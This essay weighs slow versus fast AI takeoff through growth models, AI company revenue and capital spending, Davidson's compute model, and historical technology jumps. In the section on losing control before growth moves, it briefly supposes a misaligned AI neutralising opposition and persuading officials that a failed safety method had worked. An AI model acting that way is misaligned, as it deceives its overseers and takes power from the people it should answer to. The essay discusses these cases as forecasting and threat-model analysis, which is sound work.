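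Suppose every product needs the same fixed set of tasks, AI does a share f of them at no cost, and people move immediately to the remaining tasks. Output is then 1/(1 − f) times its original level. It is 1.11 times the original level when AI does 10% of the tasks, 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90%, and 100 times at 99%.

Most of the gain does come at the end, as the argument requires. But a doubling at the halfway point would be the largest economic event in modern history, so bottlenecks of this kind limit the early effect without hiding it. The result of the test depends on how the share rises:

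- If AI takes over another 10% of tasks every year, output first doubles within a year when the share goes from 80% to 90%. It has already tripled in the preceding four years, so the takeoff is slow.
- If the share triples every year, output first doubles within a year when the share goes from 20% to 60%. It has grown by only about 25% in the preceding four years, so the takeoff is fast.

Early gains will be smaller than this if the time AI saves doesn't go into the remaining tasks. Anthropic's engineers, for example, reported a fourfold gain in productivity, but the company found no sustained doubling of its research speed.

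In the discussion of *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, one commenter argued that, because of Amdahl's law, people and AI gain almost nothing from working together, and said they would think slow takeoff likely if persuaded otherwise. Christiano thought the gains were already large because people make up for what AI does badly, for example by managing long projects while AI does the short tasks in them. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow.

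The fixed-task model supports Christiano on this point. An AI that could do only half of every job would produce nothing on its own, but people working with it could produce twice as much as before. The fast view also requires that teams of people and AI gain much less than this in practice, and that AI becomes able to do the last tasks at nearly the same time.

Economists' models mostly describe what happens after human-level AI, so they don't settle whether fast and slow takeoff views make different predictions before it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, found that standard growth models often predict explosive growth by default once AI can replace human labour on most or all tasks, which is consistent with both views.

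### Losing control before growth moves

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that instead of economic growth, people should watch for the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks this point will probably come before growth picks up.

Faster growth and a loss of control would both follow from advances in AI, but perhaps from different advances, and each after its own delay. Kokotajlo says that anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that the advances are closely related and that the delays are similar. He gives several ways they could come apart:

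- An AI that cost $1 million a day to run would be too expensive to replace many workers, but a political faction could afford it as an adviser.
- Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Wars can be quicker. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico.
- A misaligned AI might only need to neutralise its opposition. If its developer's safety method had failed, it could help to convince officials that the method had worked, which many respected people would already be saying.
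- Rival powers might keep their best AI to themselves, so that it never reached the market.

He also cites European expansion as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans, and he thinks it was already clear who would dominate the world, even though growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850.

A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* answered that growth was already accelerating by then. The commenter's very uncertain figures put average growth at 0.09% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.18% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.41% from 1700 to 1820. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output, since growth would presumably speed up there first.

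The commenter is right about the trend, but a rise from 0.09% to 0.18% is far too small for anyone alive at the time to have noticed. The precedent therefore still supports Kokotajlo on whether people would get a warning, though it is a single case and he cautions against relying heavily on it.

Christiano remained unconvinced. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each version and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one arrived. This is plausible for software, which a company can update for all its customers in a day, but less so for robots and factories. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but didn't change his mind much.

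Kokotajlo's argument doesn't imply that takeoff will be fast. In one of his scenarios, profitable AI products have alarmed everybody, many developers are competing, and there have been smaller accidents to learn from. But new technology takes years to spread, so growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, which counts a takeoff as slow if output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, yet people had plenty of warning. In another scenario, a government requisitions the country's large computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opposition but is too expensive to change the economy much, so the four-year doubling comes first. This takeoff is slow by the test, even though people lost control near its beginning.

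Daniel Kokotajlo would judge takeoff speed by five conditions before the point of no return: whether there are smaller failures to learn from, whether AI systems differ from one another, whether people are worried about AI risk, whether many projects are close to the leading one, and whether the world has become strange. These are closer than GDP growth to what people want to know, but he admits that they have no precise criteria, so it would be hard to settle a bet with them.

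### Regulation and slow adoption

Yudkowsky expects flat growth because he thinks regulators and cautious institutions will keep AI out of most of the economy. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says cleverness brings economic rewards only when there is enough of it to get around bureaucracy. His example is Bitcoin, which escaped regulators and grew to a trillion dollars, whereas a digital currency only slightly better than the ones governments had already banned would have failed. He asks where there is room for a general AI revolution, short of AI that could overthrow governments.

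Christiano answered by listing factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He accepted that some jurisdictions would refuse to build things but thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that rich countries already consistently make the same mistakes, and that all of them reject open borders even though these would greatly increase output.

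Open borders are a fair example of a large gain that governments refuse, but voters have many reasons besides output to care about immigration, and fewer to care whether a solar panel factory in a neighbouring country is fully automated. If one large country allowed AI in its factories and grew by 20% a year, the others would be under great pressure to follow.

On either view, slow adoption delays the economic effects of AI. Firms took decades to reorganise around steam engines, electric motors and computers, and the cost of reorganising can even reduce growth at first. So someone who expects a slow takeoff should still expect a period when AI is useful but growth is ordinary. Christiano argues that this delay will shrink, because today's AI is slow to deploy, very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, and intermediate systems will fall somewhere between the two.

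The time AI takes to spread through the economy can determine whether growth looks gradual or abrupt. Suppose weaker AI takes five years to spread, and AI strong enough to spread by itself arrives three years after the weaker AI. Both would then affect output at nearly the same time, and growth data alone would show an abrupt change.

### Whether growth has jumped before

Kokotajlo also worked on AI Impacts' study of past growth, which found only two apparent cases of a fast takeoff, both before 3000 BC. Growth after 1300 came close, as output doubled in 300 years after failing to double in the previous 1,200. AI Impacts doesn't count it because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so the later growth was partly a recovery.

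The older of the two apparent cases, around the beginning of agriculture, rests on an extrapolation. Before then, output took 15,000 years to rise by $0.6 billion, a third of the $1.8 billion needed to double. At that pace, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, well over the test's limit of 24,000. The conclusion is probably right, but it depends on a few very rough estimates.

The worked example suggests how agriculture might fail the test without any sudden event. A small farming sector could have grown much faster than foraging for thousands of years before it was large enough to affect the total. So even a clear precedent for a fast takeoff by this definition would be weak evidence of an abrupt change.

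### The growth bet

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a bet on 10% growth in a year, Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a year that was only a recovery from a pandemic. Christiano later offered more careful terms, giving a 25% chance that real growth would exceed 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Both men had to find the accounting plausible, and the growth had to come clearly from automation. Yudkowsky would win once the end looked too close for four such years, for instance if output grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before.

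Under this offer, Yudkowsky can win early only if takeoff is already under way. Otherwise he has to wait until 2045, when a win would tell people little. If he gave the event a 5% chance, against Christiano's 25%, its failure to happen would favour his view by only about 1.3 to 1 (0.95/0.75), while its happening would favour Christiano's by 5 to 1. Christiano called this unsatisfying. He could offer a higher probability with a later deadline, but that would make it even harder for Yudkowsky to win.

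Christiano might not be paid in time either. In the 2.5-fold row of the table, growth in the first four consecutive years above 10% is 17%, 36%, 67% and 100%, so he would collect only after output had doubled within a year. The bet settles earlier if AI grows more slowly. If AI output doubles each year, growth is about 10%, 18%, 31% and 47%, and total output does not double within a year afterwards.

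### What the figures show in late 2026

Christiano thought the biggest question was probably how much AGI systems would earn before AI transformed the world. If they earned tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thought a slow takeoff by his test was very likely. If they earned only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff met his test would depend heavily on how one counted investors' valuations of AI companies.

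The best current figures come from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing. Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (ABC Color, 2026) gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, against $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Quarterly figures in such filings are usually unaudited. *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (Kahawatungu, 2026) reports $5.0 billion for 2023 through 2025 combined.

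OpenAI's figures are all unaudited and come from press reports. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to one unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Reports of its annualised revenue, the yearly total at the current pace, differ. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months. The $10 billion quarter, an average pace of $40 billion a year, fits the lower figure much better.

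Together the two companies had about $27 billion in revenue in the quarter, an annual rate of about $108 billion. The sum is rough because they count revenue differently. The annual figure is about 0.1% of world output, which is somewhat over $100 trillion. If AI's contribution to output equalled this revenue and tripled every year, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 1.8 in the third. So even on a slow takeoff view, AI's effect on world growth should be nearly invisible now.

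Revenue is an imperfect measure of that contribution. Customers may gain much more than they pay, and price cuts lower revenue without lowering use. Anthropic says that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

In the worked example, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is roughly a tripling every year, or about 32% growth a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second, and OpenAI's by nearly 50%. If AI output kept growing that fast until it rivalled human output, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test. The rapid growth that people cite for the slow view would therefore support the fast view if it continued, while a slowdown like the one reported at OpenAI this autumn would make a long build-up more likely.

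Adoption is growing much more slowly than revenue. The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share is about 41%. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from the production of goods and services to any business function, so these shares are not comparable with earlier ones.

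Most of the revenue growth must then come from customers who spend much more than before. The number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to about 11,900 in the year to September, according to Kahawatungu. This concentration is consistent with Christiano's view. He said in 2021 that Google and its peers might make up 10% to 20% of the US economy in his scenario, so wide adoption needn't involve many people.

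The case for an early transformation is weakest on what firms gain from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity so far. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% in total over the next three years. The survey came before most of this year's growth in revenue, and executives may not notice small effects.

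People who expect a slow takeoff can fairly claim that AI short of human level already brings in a lot of revenue, and that regulation hasn't prevented it. Christiano said in 2021 that AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year just by redirecting existing spending on technology research, and the industry is now approaching that level. But this means AI could have reached its current revenue without transforming anything.

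Most firms report no gain so far, which people who expect a fast takeoff can fairly cite as evidence for their view. Ordinary growth in world output doesn't favor their view, because on these numbers both views predict it.

AI revenue should distinguish the two views sooner than economic output. Under Yudkowsky's model, AI revenue almost certainly won't reach trillions of dollars before the end. If the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would approach $1 trillion a year in late 2028 and $3 trillion in late 2029, while world economic growth would still be less than two percentage points above normal.

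## Investment in computing before human-level AI

Companies buy chips long before AI earns enough to pay for them, so spending on computing could distinguish the two views earlier than revenue could. Christiano expects both a slow takeoff and very heavy spending because AI somewhat below human level will already be valuable, and investors will keep paying to improve it until the cheap gains are gone. In 2021 he thought money would pour in until the main limit was a shortage of skilled people. He expected that a newcomer then couldn't leap ahead as DeepMind did in Go, because it would be competing with an industry that had already spent trillions on research.

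Suppose that each doubling of a field's total spending to date produces the same amount of progress. If the field has spent $10 million, a $10 billion project produces about ten doublings. If it has spent $1 trillion, the same project produces about a seventieth of one doubling.

The older fast-takeoff view has no such build-up. *Foom & Doom 1* recounts a version in which a small team with very little computing takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months by having it improve itself. By 2021 Yudkowsky was imagining larger sums. He described a company's board putting $100 million into scaling up one system after an exciting result, and he thought somebody might spend $1 billion on the key route to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. According to Christiano's argument, such a jump in spending shouldn't happen.

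### Whether investors would see it coming

Yudkowsky objected that investors have less foresight than the argument assumes. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he pointed to Evergrande, a Chinese property company whose troubles were shaking markets that week, although he had read about them several weeks earlier. Far more people can sell a share than can build an advanced AI. He asked why wise investment would make AI's effects arrive early and smoothly if prices still react late and abruptly in markets full of professionals. Christiano answered that the market as a whole had fallen only 1.5% since the previous Friday. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger price swings closer to Evergrande.

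It is also hard to decide what counts as the field. Small start-ups sometimes succeed where companies with far more money have failed, and one can always say afterwards that the start-up was in a neglected field of its own. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in advance by describing his odd prototype as outside the main areas of investment.

Christiano thought the atomic bomb was about the most extreme case in history, and that even the bomb was less extreme than what Yudkowsky expects from AI. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, which he didn't think was a coincidence.

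Yudkowsky summed up his complaint by saying that Christiano's world contains no secrets, meaning valuable routes to AGI that only a few people know about. A reader replied that the slow view allows many secrets worth about $1 billion each, which different companies find at different times, and rules out only a single enormous one. That seems right, and it makes the dispute about the size of the largest remaining discovery. Total spending can show that many people are looking for such a discovery, but not its size.

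### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the investment argument its fullest form in 2023. His model measures AI by effective computing, which is the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for better software:

effective computing = money spent × calculations per dollar × software efficiency

The largest training runs of 2022 used about 10²⁴ calculations. Davidson's model draws on an earlier estimate that human-level AI would need about 10³⁵ with the software of the time. He estimated that training an AI able to do all tasks would most likely take around 10,000 times as much computing as training one able to do 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value, with a range from ten to a billion times. Brain sizes suggest a small gap, since the difference between people who can do a fifth of jobs and people who can do the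 hardest ones corresponds to less than a factor of ten. But GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much effective computing as GPT-3, for what looks like a smaller improvement than going from 20% to 100%.

Three processes close the gap, and each speeds up the others. Impressive AI attracts money, which buys larger training runs. More capable AI does a growing share of the research on chips and software. Better software lets each chip do more AI work, including more research. Davidson assumed that after a "wakeup" date, investment grows about as fast as munitions spending in wartime, or as the chip industry did in its fastest years.

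The table shows how much the spending matters by giving the time needed to cross the gap at a constant pace, before allowing for AI's help with research. Davidson expected effective computing to grow about tenfold a year for a while. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency alone triples each year.

| Size of the gap | Effective computing grows tenfold a year | Only software improves, threefold a year |
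|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 1 billion | 9 years | 19 years |

The most likely gap is shorter than the four years in the middle row once AI's own research is included. Davidson's median was about three years from 20% to 100%, and he expected superintelligence one to twelve months after that.

The model also has to say how far the work that AI can't do holds everything else back. Davidson borrowed a formula that economists use for replacing workers with machines. In a simplified form, where AI does one half of the work and people or laboratories do the other, it is:

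output = (½ × AI workᵖ + ½ × other work^ᵖ)^(1/ᵖ)

If p is 0 or higher, output can grow without limit as AI work grows. Davidson chose −0.5, so with the other work fixed at 1, unlimited AI work raises output to at most (½)⁻², or four times its original level. AI has to take over more kinds of work to get past that limit, so progress in his model depends on both the number of chips and the share of tasks AI can do.

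Every input to Davidson's model is an educated guess, and its predicted date for AGI changes a lot when the guesses change. The sharp acceleration is less sensitive to them, but it disappears if adding researchers hardly speeds up research, if bottlenecks are close to absolute, or under the values Davidson labelled conservative. So the model is good evidence that a smooth process can finish in a few years, but weaker evidence that it will.

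### Revisions to the model

Davidson put the wakeup date at around 2034 and AGI in the early 2040s. A few months after the model came out, Scott Alexander thought the wakeup date already looked too late. An earlier wakeup also affects takeoff speed, because if investors commit their money before AI can do 20% of tasks, less new money is left to speed up progress from 20% to 100%. Christiano made the same point in 2021, saying that takeoff could be faster than he expected if human investment surged right at the end.

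Spending on AI has much less room to grow than it did in 2021. In that year, Christiano put spending on AI research at $10 billion a year, or 0.01% of world output, so it could have grown a thousandfold before reaching 10%. Construction and equipment for data centres now take about two-thirds of 1%, so spending can grow only about fifteenfold before it reaches the same share. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things. On these figures, a late surge in spending could once have covered three of the four tenfold increases in Davidson's most likely gap, but now it could cover little more than one.

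Davidson's later work puts more weight on software. In 2025, he and Thomas Houlden estimated a 60% chance that, once AI had automated AI research, better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. On these estimates, the last stage of a takeoff could be abrupt even if spending on chips stopped growing.

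Epoch AI's GATE model, also from 2025, has no wakeup date. Its investors choose how much to spend by weighing the cost of computing against the future output from automation. At the default settings, they invest trillions of dollars almost at once, several times what companies actually spent that year. Either real investors think full automation is further off or less likely than GATE assumes, or they can't raise and spend money that quickly. Christiano had suggested something like the second explanation when he said that a lack of well-informed money would stop AI research from absorbing more than trillions of dollars.

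### What people predicted and what companies spent

In the comments on Christiano's 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky listed some events that he thought more likely if Christiano was right, including somebody spending $10 trillion on training one AI model. Christiano didn't accept this as his forecast. He expected nobody to spend that much until after people had faced the danger of AI escaping human control. He claimed only to give "$1B training runs" a much higher probability than Yudkowsky did, and added that views usually get "modestly undermined" and are seldom falsified.

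Training runs costing $1 billion have probably happened. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about that much. Companies seldom publish the cost of a run, and the total depends on whether one counts staff and failed experiments. Epoch AI estimated, also in 2024, that the computing used in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from software, effective computing would grow 12- to 15-fold a year, slightly faster than Davidson assumed.

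The clearest figures are for capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter results (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*), and Alphabet has raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*). The total is therefore above $725 billion unless Microsoft or Meta has cut back. Some of the money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

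Spending ten trillion dollars on one model is still a long way off. Even if the four companies' combined spending kept growing by 77% a year and all of it went into a single training run, it would not pass that sum until 2031.

### Whether this surprised the fast view

Yudkowsky's model came close to ruling out the trillions of investment that Christiano expected. He thought investment would rise quickly only if AI could make huge profits that regulators couldn't block. Current spending is below the trillions he objected to, so he hasn't been refuted, but his reasons pointed towards much less than the current amount. People who held Christiano's view expected roughly what happened, which should count modestly in Christiano's favour.

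Heavy investment in computing counts less against other versions of the fast view. People who expect today's kind of AI to automate AI research within a few years, as in *AI 2027*, also expect companies to spend enormous sums before then. The investment mostly contradicts the older picture of a small team building human-level AI, which many people who expect a fast takeoff had already abandoned.

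Byrnes still holds the fast takeoff view. He thinks the money is going into the wrong kind of AI. Whether or not language models earn enough to justify the investment, he could still expect the new kind to come from researchers working with small models. Current figures don't rule this out. The four companies' spending is nearly seven times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at its current annual rate, so much of it depends on hopes of future revenue. When Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether the trillions he expected would come from hope or from profits already earned, Christiano said largely from hope. Investors' hopes are much weaker evidence of a gradual transformation than customers' payments.

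Yudkowsky also considers money less important than Christiano does. He guessed that doubling the world's computing hardware would bring AGI forward by perhaps three months, while Christiano guessed that it was worth about a year of software progress. If the stock of chips grew by 77% in a year, that growth would be worth about ten weeks by Yudkowsky's figure and about ten months by Christiano's. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's figure has little reason to treat capital spending as an important indicator.

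### A stock of chips waiting for better software

Heavy spending on computing may make a low-cost jump in AI capability less likely, but it also makes any jump that does happen larger. Training an AI takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that can train a human-level AI can immediately run a vast number of copies.

In Davidson's worked example, a training run uses 10³² calculations over four months. A tenth of the same chips could run 100 million AI researchers, each needing 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Davidson assumed that doubling the efficiency of AI software would by then take about 4 million years of one researcher's work. If the AIs could divide the work perfectly, they would finish in about two weeks, which he rounded up to a month. With a hundredth as many chips running AIs, there would be 1 million AI researchers, and the same doubling would take four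 years.

Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to replace language models and reach human level, with each copy needing only about one gaming card to run. He therefore thinks the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies when the first arrives. On his view, companies that build data centres for language models are also building them for whatever replaces those models. More spending would then make the eventual takeoff more abrupt, even though the spending looks like Christiano's gradual build-up.

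Someone who expects a slow takeoff can answer that these chips will already be running the best AI available. If that AI does much of the world's work, a new system adds only its improvement over existing AI. This answer works if AI improves in small steps, but it doesn't address the view of Byrnes, who expects the new system to use the same chips thousands of times more efficiently. The stock of chips affects how much such a discovery would matter, but it is little evidence about whether anyone will make it.

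### Spending that would count as decisive

In 2021 Yudkowsky asked why Christiano's argument needed trillions of dollars of investment, when the chip industry invested hundreds of billions and it was already hard to make a chip 50% better than those of TSMC, the leading manufacturer. Christiano agreed that pulling ahead is hard, though still possible, at hundreds of billions. Investment in AI has now reached that level. If a $1 billion project overtook the whole AI industry next year, it would be much stronger evidence against his view than AlphaGo was, because he could no longer say that few people had been working on the problem.

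He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from a total of $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Nothing like that has happened. At 77% a year, spending takes four years to grow tenfold.

Christiano expected the design and production of computer hardware and software to reach 10–20% of the economy by the time AI takes over its own improvement. Yudkowsky said that if computing production quadrupled from 2.5% of world output, adding nearly 10% to the total, it would start to feel like part of an explosion in AI's abilities. A rise to about 10% would therefore fit both views, but its speed would distinguish them. Christiano expects years of growth in which AI is already doing valuable work, while Yudkowsky's explosion might produce most of the increase in a few months.

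A collapse in spending would be harder to interpret. If investors gave up in 2028 because AI earned too little, Christiano's account of weaker AI would look wrong, at least for language models, and Yudkowsky and Byrnes would have been right to doubt those models. The chips would still be available to others.

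## Capability jumps between model generations

Companies buy chips continuously, but the public sees AI's abilities rise in steps, when companies release new models. A jump is a step far above the earlier trend on some measure. A score that doubles every year is on trend when it doubles again, so fast progress alone isn't a jump. People have to choose the measure beforehand because, once they know the outcome, they can usually find one graph that makes it look smooth and another that makes it look sudden.

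The two views appear to make different predictions about capability jumps between model generations. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano expects AI to become more useful in each field in small steps, and to move slowly through the range of human ability on many tasks. He told Yudkowsky that the fast view should predict AI "quickly jumping to superhuman in lots of domains".

Yudkowsky agrees that some measure of AI progress will follow a smooth line whatever happens. He wrote that people could use such lines to predict every sudden change if they had watched AI develop on a few other planets and seen where along the lines the changes came. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can identify the right measure in advance, and whether it has any known connection to the changes that matter.

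### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of 38 trends, illustrates its method with a measure that stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If the measure reaches 800 five years later, it has gained 200 units that would normally have taken 100 years, so the new value is 95 years early. The researchers called a jump moderate if it was 10 to 100 years early and large if it was more than 100. They counted a jump as robust only if the earlier trend was regular enough for the new value to be a clear break from it.

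The ten events behind the large, robust jumps include an Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. This is an upper limit for technology in general because of how the researchers chose the trends. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, a base rate of 24%. He assumes that closer investigation would confirm a third of the 12, which leaves 4 of 50, or 8%. A reader replied that even 8% may be too high.

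Many of the jumps depend on the choice of measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar, though its evidence on cost is weak. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships needed more than a week, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

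How large a jump looks also depends on the curve used to extrapolate earlier progress. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a constant percentage growth trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that the size of British warships had been following.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes got faster for another 16 years before they had enough range to make the crossing. When one flew across non-stop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. The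 record for crossing speed jumped because aeroplanes gained the necessary range only after years of improvement in speed.

Someone who followed aeroplanes as well as Atlantic crossings could have expected this. Grace says the same of the first intercontinental missile in 1957. A ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone who noticed that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that the speed record would jump when a rocket first had the range.

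Christiano expects AI to follow the usual pattern for a new technology, which starts out worse than the old one and then catches up. In a small field, nobody notices until the new technology takes the lead. In a field that attracts a lot of money, people start watching and investing well before then, so they can see two smooth curves and estimate when the curves will cross. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. The crossing point is predictable if the right curves are public and people know which threshold matters, as they did with the width of the Atlantic. For many AI abilities, nobody knows the equivalent threshold.

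Grace also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is often the start of a period of faster progress.

AI Impacts examined only two trends in AI and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in either. Chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. But ten years is a very coarse threshold for AI, because a far smaller jump could decide who controls the technology. At its recent pace, the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise about 150 points in ten years, six times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

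### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In three-digit addition, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero however much training they had received, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. This looked like good evidence that AI could gain abilities without warning.

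Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the effect came from the scoring. In a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities appeared under one of two measures that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. They also made emergent abilities appear in image-recognition networks by choosing a suitable measure.

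Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and one mistake ruins the result. Suppose also that each new generation of models gets individual steps right 8 percentage points more often than the last.

| Generation | Steps done correctly | Ten-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 66% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 74% | 5% |
| 4 | 82% | 14% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% |
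| 6 | 98% | 82% |

The last column shows three generations failing almost completely, and then the sixth gaining 47 points at once. The middle column and the number of steps are enough to predict every row. The right transformation makes this alarming-looking curve a straight line, as it does for Fermi's neutron counts.

That favours Christiano if people know the number of steps. But the jump in the abrupt column is real, even though the other column is smooth. The all-or-nothing score is the correct one for a customer who wants a program that works, or for a hacker who must complete all ten steps to break in.

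In the 2021 discussion of Yudkowsky and Christiano's debate, participants argued about whether GPT-3's abilities had been predictable. One thought GPT-3 had been perhaps two years ahead on a standard test of how well a model predicts text, and otherwise unsurprising. Another replied that nobody in 2018 had said what a model with that score would be able to do, such as learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions. He challenged anyone who found GPT-3 predictable to list what the next, larger models would do. The text score was easy to forecast, but the forecast left out the abilities people cared about. The first participant still expected most scores on particular tasks to follow the text score closely, but admitted that arithmetic might be an exception.

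Whether progress looks smooth can depend as much on what it is plotted against as on how it is measured. In the follow-up conversation with Cotra, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Yudkowsky asked whether any measure would capture the change in kind that many people felt. Christiano pointed out that GPT-3 had cost about 100 times as much. Progress can be smooth when plotted against spending but jump when plotted against time, if spending suddenly rises.

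### The same models on different measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen steadily since 2024. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimated trend of 14 to 15. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch finds one change of pace, with the best score rising about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This was an increase in the growth rate, not a sudden jump in the score.

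Results on ARC-AGI-3 over the same period look very different. The benchmark tests whether an AI can work out how unfamiliar interactive puzzles operate, and people can solve all of them. The table gives the best results that the ARC Prize Foundation reported in 2026 with its standard software, plus Astra's result with software that uses OpenAI's own method of managing the model's context. The last column is the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures, which is commonly used to put percentages on a scale with no floor or ceiling.

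| Month and model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| March, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| July, Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| September, GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| September, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's method | 99.9% | 6.9 |

On the standard software, the score's rise looks like a sharp acceleration in points but a steady trend in log-odds. The score rose by about 7 points a month from March to July and by 24 points a month from July to September. In log-odds, it rose by about 1.1 a month and then by about 1.0. With OpenAI's software, the July to September rise in log-odds would be almost 6 a month, on the same day and with the same model.

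The steady version is weak evidence for gradual progress, because it is easy to find a scale that straightens three points after seeing them. The other versions don't give much support for jumps either. ARC-AGI-3 was new in March and was designed to be hard for existing models, so there was no earlier trend to break. A forecast made in late July that stated the scale and the software would have been a fair test. Extending the log-odds line from the first two scores gives about 66% for early September, close to the standard result.

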